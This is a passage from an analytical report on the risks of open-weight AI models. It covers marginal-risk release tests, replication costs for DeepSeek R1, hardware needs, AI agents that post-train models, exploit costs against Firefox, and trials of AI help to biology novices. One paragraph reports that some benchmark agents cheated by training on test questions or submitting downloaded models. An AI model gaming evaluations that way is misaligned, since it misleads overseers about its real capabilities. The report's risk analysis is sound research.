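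Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines argues that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily work out on its own. It treats this as a hypothesis and concedes that a model that reasons well enough might rederive what the developer removed. Hacking skill overlaps more heavily with ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 became better at attacks during training aimed largely at software work, and a developer could hardly filter out programming and still sell a coding model.

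### Small steps and a moving baseline

No defence yet guarantees much, so developers usually justify an open release by its marginal risk. They argue that when people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another mainly deprives researchers, companies and defenders of something useful. OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss added little to existing open models. Thinking Machines reasoned the same way about Inkling, noting that models at least as strong in the dangerous areas were already available.

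A single release often does add little to what is already available, but every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. When Amazon (2026) announced its open model Ergo in December, it reported scores on the DeepSWE programming test of 69.5 for GLM-5.3, 74.2 for Ergo and 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new model scoring 75 would have been a clear advance if GLM-5.3 were still the best open model, but it adds nothing now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available. DeepSWE does not measure danger, but scores on tests that do can rise in the same way.

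An invented example shows how the steps add up. Suppose that the chance of a serious attack using open models is 1 per cent a year, and that developers may release any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. A new model comes out every two months and adds 0.4 points. After n releases,

yearly risk = starting risk + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where each d is the risk that one release added to the total before it. After two years and twelve releases, the yearly risk is 1 + 12 × 0.4 = 5.8 per cent. Every release passed the test, and the risk is nearly six times what it was. If the developers had measured each model against the situation at the start, the second release would already have failed, because together the first two added 0.8 points.

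OpenAI's researchers warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to a high or critical level without any one of them making a clear jump, so they recommend also considering absolute risk. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, give a similar warning. Several releases might make almost no difference until one supplies the last skill that attackers lacked, and its benchmark gain could be as small as the others'.

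Defenders of the marginal test have two good replies. One is that a developer controls only its own release. If a competitor will publish an equivalent model two months later, holding back avoids an extra 0.4 points of yearly risk for two months, or about 0.07 points in all, which is a small benefit for giving up a useful product. But the argument is poor when applied to all developers together, because each can say that someone else would publish anyway, which stays true partly because the others say it too. A rule that binds every major developer would avoid much more than 0.07 points of risk.

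The other reply is that old risks fade as software owners repair flaws and defenders learn to use the same models. Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve. In the example above, if half of each addition disappeared within a year, the total after two years would be about 3.7 per cent instead of 5.8, and it would never rise above about 4.7 per cent, however many such releases followed. That is an improvement, but the marginal test only compares each release with the previous one, so someone still has to decide whether a total of 4.7 per cent is acceptable.

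A fixed threshold stops open release at a set level of capability, however small the last step was. Tse and colleagues would scale testing to how close a model is to the closed frontier, but also suspend any release that crosses a set "red line". They want lower limits for open models than for closed ones, since the developer cannot take the weights back. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue for requiring safety assurances before powerful open releases, and warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

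OpenAI's "High" level in biology requires a model to give novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift", enough to let them create known biological threats. The size of that uplift depends on what the novices are assumed to have without the model. If that includes last month's open models, the threshold rises with every release. To keep the threshold fixed, its definition has to specify a fixed comparison, such as a novice with internet search and no AI model.

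Outsiders also need to know where the threshold is and whether it has changed, or they can't tell whether a model has crossed it. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same between models. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests sharing any changes before the evaluations begin.

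Because every test gives a lower bound on capability, the threshold for a measured score has to be below the dangerous level. The gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how far below. Post-training alone raised the same base model's ExploitBench score by 30 points in about two months. If 50 per cent had been the dangerous level, GLM-5.2 would have looked safe by more than 25 points, but the later gain was larger than that margin.

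## What published recipes, compute and skill contribute

Z.ai could turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months because it already had the training methods, chips and staff. Anyone else who downloads the same weights has to get these too. Some are now cheap or free, since developers publish training methods, cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and AI agents can do part of a machine-learning engineer's job.

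In principle, the value of a resource is the time it saves:

time saved = T(actor, capability, resources without it) − T(actor, capability, resources with it)

Researchers can rarely run that comparison on a whole project, so they use partial measures, such as the cost of repeating a published result. The savings also don't simply add up, because a training method saves no time for someone without chips to run it on.

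### A recipe that others could follow

A published recipe replaces trial and error. The best-known recipe is the one for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before answering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls DeepSeek's published training method the de facto reference for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

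DeepSeek started with V3, a general model it had already built, and gave it problems whose answers software could check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model made several attempts at each problem, and the training then made the better attempts more likely. To decide how much credit each attempt deserved, DeepSeek compared it with the others in its group:

credit = (mark for this attempt − average mark of the group) / standard deviation of the group's marks

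Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. This method avoids training a second model to judge the first.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on a US school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The next step was another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover R1.

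DeepSeek did not publish its training data or every detail of the method. The press also reported suspicions that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, in which case the published recipe would have lacked something important. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but attempts to follow the recipe are better evidence. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys many such attempts and reports that they reached comparable performance using open data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, drew a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, although he could not be completely sure.

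The word "comparable" needs care here, because much of this work used far smaller models. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes two examples. TinyZero, from UC Berkeley, reproduced some of R1-Zero's behaviour very cheaply, with about 300 lines of core code. OpenThinker-32B, fine-tuned on only 114,000 examples, matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had derived from R1. Neither project rebuilt the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They are good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that a small team could carry it out at full size.

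The 32-billion-parameter model that OpenThinker matched was distilled, meaning it was trained on another model's outputs. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open models, and two of them outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding. Distillation also worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to the small models. Someone who can get enough answers from a strong model can therefore skip the most demanding part of the recipe. Distillation is mainly a way of catching up, though, because it requires a strong model that already exists.

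### What the $294,000 left out

Scientific American reports that R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's technical paper, gives the amounts of computing. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data:

512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $294,000. This notional rental price covers only the final runs and excludes the earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed attempts and salaries.

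The $294,000 figure for R1 also leaves out the cost of its base model, V3, on which DeepSeek spent about $6 million, according to Scientific American. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* sets the R1 figure beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, which compares the last stage of one project with the most expensive stage of others.

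The low figure is still useful for estimating latency, because DeepSeek published V3's weights. Someone repeating the work would not have to pay to train V3, and the recipe would help them avoid many of the failures, though they would still need engineers. The two main runs took 278 hours, or less than 12 days. Most groups would probably need longer than that to obtain 512 chips and get them working together.

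### Running a model and training one

Training is a one-off cost, while the cost of running a model grows with use:

total cost = training cost + number of uses × cost per use

Someone with downloaded weights starts with a training cost of zero and adds to it only by training the model further. They still need enough chips to hold the model in memory:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

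GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, storing them takes ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before allowing for the model's working memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 35. Storing each parameter in half a byte roughly halves these numbers, usually with some loss of quality. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports that R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. This saves a lot of calculation but little memory, because the model may need any of the other parameters for the next word.

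*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2.50 to $3 an hour in March 2026. At that rate, renting ten would cost $600 to $720 a day. Buying ten would cost several hundred thousand dollars, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Many individuals could therefore afford to run a very large open model for a few days, but few could afford to buy the equipment.

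Retraining every weight, known as full fine-tuning, takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the software must also store information about how to adjust each weight. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of additional ones. Tse and colleagues expect skilled developers to use such methods on a single machine, and expect full fine-tuning to require a professional team.

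Smaller models need less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to an excerpt on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. It had listed no update by late November 2026. *A year to fix security*, a programmer's post on jyn.dev, argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-Flash, another Z.ai model, day and night. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the 2025 finding still holds.

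### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

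Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that gains in compute efficiency let more actors afford a given capability (the access effect) and let everyone get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The best-funded developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually remain the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. This gives them and governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

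The size of the access effect depends on how far an actor's budget is from the frontier. If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold each year, and chip prices stay the same, an actor with a constant budget has to wait

years until affordable = ln(today's cost / actor's budget) / ln(6)

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, an actor with $100 million could afford an equally capable model in 1.3 years, and an actor with $1 million in 3.9 years. The frontier will have advanced by then, partly because the leading developers keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its computing spending is growing fourfold a year. If a constant share of that spending goes to training, Anthropic's effective training compute grows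 24-fold a year, compared with sixfold for an actor with a constant budget, so the poorer actor falls further behind even as it gets closer to any fixed level of capability.

The calculation applies only to actors who train their own models. Open-weight models have recently trailed the closed frontier by months, so a published model could save the actor with $1 million more than three years of waiting, far more than any recipe or chip discount discussed here would save.

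The sixfold figure is also an average across frontier models, and outsiders benefit from a better method only once it is published, leaked or rediscovered. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* adds that training is now a worse proxy for total cost, because reasoning models can also use a lot of computing when they run.

### Agents that train other models

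Fine-tuning takes chips and the skill to choose the data, method and settings and to notice when a run has gone wrong. Rank and colleagues tested how much of this work AI agents can do. For each task, they gave an agent a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code or training data. A base model has been through only the first large training run, so it often fails to answer in the right format. Each agent faced 28 tasks, which paired four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests.

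In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It began training on about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent. The agent's fees for this attempt were $4.62.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) repeated the benchmark eight months later with newer agents. These are the weighted average scores from the two studies:

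| Who did the post-training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Nobody, but the prompt included worked examples | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer software, November 2026 | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

In March the best agent closed 36 per cent of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and by November the best had closed 72 per cent. Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts achieved most of the March gain without any training. Measured from the base models' scores with those examples, the agents closed 15 per cent of the remaining gap in March and 63 per cent in November, which is an even faster improvement.

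GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so the expertise it supplies can also be downloaded. It scored 31.7 in a general-purpose coding tool. TrainExplorer added a library of more than 300 research papers and made the agents change one part of the training at a time so they could tell what had helped. In a test on the smallest base model, removing the planning stage that uses the library lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, so published recipes help agents as well as people.

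The software around a model can matter even more than this. In March, the older GLM-4.7 did no better than leaving the base models alone, but with ANDES, a tool that helps agents create training data, it scored 33.4. An analyst who relied on the March result would have concluded that these weights could supply no training skill. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trains agents on a large supply of post-training tasks to build the skill into the model itself. If a developer published the weights of such an agent, its users would need less special software.

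Agents have sometimes outperformed professional developers on a narrow target. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of using software functions, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. But Google wanted a model that was good at many things, and the agent had to improve only one score. Someone seeking a single dangerous capability would likewise have only one thing to improve.

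Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they found online. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to catch this, and any cheating it missed would make the agents look more skilled than they are. Downloading a finished model would, however, be a sensible shortcut for a real actor.

Each attempt cost at most about $30 in chip rental, and fees for Opus 4.6 averaged about $21 to $27. But GLM-5.3 is nearly 200 times the size of the largest models in the benchmark, and training it requires coordinating many chips, which the agents never had to do. The agents could also check their progress against an automatic score, whereas a project that depends on laboratory results would give them much slower feedback.

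### What one result costs

An analyst can also estimate the cost of a particular result instead of assessing each resource separately. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI, for example, reported a cost of $1,000 for each of GLM-5.3's six successful attacks on Firefox. Anthropic says expertise used to be the main obstacle to turning security fixes into attacks, and thinks frontier models have largely removed that obstacle.

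Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but the $1,000 covered only the computing for each attack once everything was in place. It spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and the construction of a realistic environment. The average price of a result is

average cost = (set-up cost + number of results × cost of each) / number of results

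The six results cost $100,000 in total, or about $16,700 each. If $94,000 of that was set-up, each result added only $1,000, so a single result would have cost $95,000 and a hundred would cost about $1,900 each. The $1,000 figure therefore matters most for an attacker who plans many attacks or gets the set-up from someone else. A competent attacker might also spend less on experiments than the researchers did, although these sums exclude the researchers' own time.

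Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Google Chrome without getting a working result, so it has no price per result for Chrome. The $1,000 figure comes only from the target where the model succeeded. Average times to a nuclear weapon have the same limitation, because they come only from the countries that built one.

The study also gives a rough idea of the time involved. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took 12. An attacker starting from nothing would spend most of their time on preparation.

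### Three actors with the same weights

The hypothetical actors and budgets below illustrate how the limiting resource can change. Each actor has GLM-5.3's weights and wants to train the model until it clearly beats every published open model at one specialised digital task. The calculations assume that each chip rents for $3 an hour and that running the model takes ten chips.

| | Individual | Criminal group | State laboratory |
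|---|---|---|---|
| People | One amateur programmer | Ten experienced hackers | 200 AI researchers |
| Budget | $5,000 | $500,000 | $500 million |
| How long the budget would run one copy | 1 week | Nearly 2 years | Centuries |
| Chip-hours the budget would buy for training instead | 1,700 | 167,000 | 167 million |
| Compared with R1's post-training | About 1% | Slightly more | Over 1,000 times as much |
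| Limiting resource | Computing power | Skill in training large models | Data and methods that leading developers keep secret |

The criminal group could pay for one run on the scale of R1's, but a serious mistake might use up the whole budget. Better agents would help this group most. They would do little for the individual, who can't afford the chips, unless someone else trained the model and published the result. The state laboratory has enough money and skill to experiment, so a newly published recipe would mainly save it time.

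A different goal would change the last row. If GLM-5.3 could already do the task, the individual could afford to run it and might lack only the skill to set it up. If the task were biological, the individual and the criminal group would probably both need laboratory skill, which chips and a training recipe would not give them.

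## What controlled trials say about help to novices

An AI model might partly make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skill by answering questions during the work. Benchmarks can't show whether this works, because they score the model's answers, not what a person can do with them. So a few research groups have run trials in which beginners attempt the same work with and without AI.

### How an uplift trial works

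In these trials, researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of two groups. One group can use AI models, and the control group gets the stated alternative, usually the internet alone. People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for instance by being better with computers. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the AI.

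The researchers also define success before they see any results, and often register the definition publicly. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure gave the most striking result, perhaps without realising it. Where possible, the people who judge the work don't know which group produced it.

The usual summary is the risk ratio. The name comes from medicine, and "risk" only means the share of people who reach the outcome:

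risk ratio = share who succeeded with AI / share who succeeded without AI

If 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio of the success rates is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. Another 200 volunteers would give a somewhat different ratio, so researchers also report a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Here the interval runs from about 1 to 4, so the true effect might be anything from no change to a quadrupled success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.6 to 2.5.

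### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a model with this skill would help a novice do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts.

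From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using AI.

The five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task and access to an equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked. The team mixed the samples from both groups before judging them so that the judges could not tell who had used AI.

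The participants had at most two weeks' experience with the main techniques, but most people would probably have done worse than they did. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Their average score on a reasoning test was about one standard deviation above the population average, and participants who scored higher were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The table gives the results for everyone who started, including the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Some of the percentages were calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

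| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
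| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79** | **0.24 to 2.62** |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team chose in advance. Slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

### Only nine people finished

The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent represent four people and five people. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the AI group would have come out ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With only nine completions, the interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

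Luck also affected which people succeeded at which task. Participants could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished the core sequence. In the AI group, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four did both. In the internet group, 14 succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production, and five did both. The AI group had more successes across the two tasks, 26 to 23, but fewer people who finished the sequence.

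The team planned the trial's size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. That would have given the trial 90 per cent power, meaning a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Far fewer people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By the standard formula, a 90 per cent chance would have required about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

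Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed. In a companion survey, they predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The trial doesn't show whether they overestimated how much AI helps, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies within its interval. Their error is a reason not to estimate an actor's latency from expert opinion alone.

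To learn more from the same data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. (The same upper limit appears in the main result by coincidence. That interval concerns people who finished all three core tasks, while this one concerns a single task.)

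Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one registered beforehand. But it uses far more of the data than a comparison of the nine completions does, and it is the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 AI models helped beginners with laboratory work. AI probably helped somewhat, but it is unlikely to have tripled the success rate.

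### Quicker starts

AI made the clearest difference to speed. Participants took an average of 33.3 days to succeed at cell culture with AI and 39.3 days without it, a saving of six days (interval one to 11). These averages count anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole period of about 53 days. The AI group also needed fewer attempts. The groups' times did not differ significantly on the other core tasks, so the saving can't be assumed to apply to a whole project.

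Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. That difference is statistically significant, but the team compared four tasks without correcting for this. Even if AI made no difference to any of the tasks, the chance of at least one result this favourable would be roughly one in ten.

The AI group also got further through tasks that it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached every step except the final step of cloning.

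One explanation is that AI helps beginners start but does not get them past the hardest steps. Another is that participants ran out of time. Half the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31 and half the internet group by day 45, which left a typical member of the internet group less than two weeks for virus production. An attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, so the completion rates probably understate what equally able people could eventually do with the same equipment.

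In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. Active Site supplied the materials and a laboratory with the equipment already set up, simplified some of the work, and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises, so nobody had to carry the product of one task into the next. The completion rates are therefore too high for an actor without this support.

### Biology questions on a computer

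The Scale AI and SecureBio experiment found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only internet search. The experiment, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Most were difficult questions about biology and laboratory problems, and some required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

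The exact figure was 4.16, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe it as "times more accurate" but label the interval as an odds ratio, which is a different measure from the risk ratio:

odds = share of answers that are right / share that are wrong

After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This multiplies accuracy by about 3.4 and the odds of a correct answer by about 3.9, so the figure of 4.16 makes more sense as an odds ratio. The improvement is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

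The design was weaker than Active Site's. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a technical background, who typically did one task each. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI, and judging by the number of questions in each set, they gave most of the answers. Alternating controls for differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves, but the result still depends on how those ten people used AI. Some of the participants also had experience testing language models.

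Novices with AI beat biology experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores. On a virology test, they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for the experts and 5.1 per cent for novices without AI. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that AI and plenty of time can make up for a lack of training on such questions, but not that the novices had become as capable as the experts.

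The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, while a model alone scored 49.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants did not use the models to their full capability, and suggest that relying on them too little may partly explain the gap. They also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices could therefore gain more from a model just by trusting it more, at least on tasks it can complete alone.

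This does not hold for every task. On a broad set of difficult academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for the best model alone.

AI made no significant difference to scores on the longest task, a virology design exercise. The control group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information, and an actor who already had the right documents would gain less. But the evidence is thin, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

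About 90 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This does not show that the safeguards never stopped anyone. When the researchers ran four models on the virology exercise without participants, two refused most or all of the questions. Open-weight models with their refusals removed might therefore add little help on ordinary biology questions but more on the most sensitive ones.

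### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the two intervals barely overlap. The interval for the computer-based result starts at about 2.4 after conversion from an odds ratio to a risk ratio, and the pooled interval for laboratory tasks ends at 2.6.

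The type of task is part of the explanation. A model can do much of the work of answering a question, but it can't hold a pipette or notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. The nuclear Nth Country Experiment also left physical work untested, since its two physicists only had to produce a design on paper.

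A trial's results also depend on how it defines success. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately, so a novice who got one question wrong could still do well on the next. In the laboratory, one wrong choice early in a task could spoil weeks of later work. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI raises the chance of getting each of the first four right from 50 to 70 per cent but leaves the last at 10 per cent. The average score over the five steps rises from 42 to 58 per cent, but the chance of finishing the project rises only from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent. Although that is a fourfold improvement, a trial with 76 people in each group would produce only about two successes in total, on average, which is too few to detect it.

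People also used the models differently. In the computer-based study, participants could paste a question into a model. Active Site's participants had to describe what was happening in front of them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have.

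In the Active Site trial, participants who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence that more use has no benefit, because those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The 2026 review argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit from AI, but all their participants had so little experience that the trial was a poor test of the idea.

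### Wrong advice before the hands-on step

Active Site's result could mean that beginners lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, or that the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out which. Their team, from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, focused on molecular cloning, the core task on which the AI group had done worse than the internet group.

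Before doing any physical work on this task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which only some were right, and had then used the wrong ones. They recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt:

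| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people, not 56, could have succeeded at the hands-on step. The success rate at that step was as high as 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent based on the original count. More people failed because they chose wrongly at the computer (31) than failed at the bench after choosing correctly (17).

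In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32 per cent of the AI group, well above the internet group's 18 per cent. This calculation is optimistic, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

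The recount also can't show how many more mistakes AI users made than people without AI, because the 29 comes from the AI group alone. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the looser count. Some participants also contributed to their bad choices by asking poor questions or leaving out information the models needed.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they handle poorly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who can't easily tell what a good question would include. Both findings concern the quality of the advice, and no new group of beginners tried that advice in a laboratory. Better answers about cloning would also not necessarily help with virus production, where most people also failed.

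### How much of a barrier is inexperience?

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. If a dangerous project requires a lot of it, AI models that only give advice will shorten a novice's latency much less than their test scores suggest. Hong and colleagues think the need for tacit knowledge may be one reason for their result. Techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would also explain the popularity of YouTube.

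Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, disagree with people who find this reassuring. Drawing on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, they and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They think biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

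The trial offers some support for both sides. The team had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. But most participants who made the right choices in cloning still failed in the lab. Fewer than one in five participants produced the virus, which was harmless, and they worked in a laboratory that someone else had stocked.

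Time, bad advice and lack of skill all contributed to these failures, and the trial was not designed to separate them. Inexperience clearly slows beginners down and probably stops many of them. But the evidence does not support treating it as a fixed barrier, because able students overcame part of it within weeks, and some failures that looked like clumsiness were wrong choices that a better model could have prevented. Neither trial tested the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, so it still rests on expert judgement. SecureBio's staff also contributed to the computer-based study and the reanalysis, so these are not three independent sources of concern.

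### No trial yet of newer or open models

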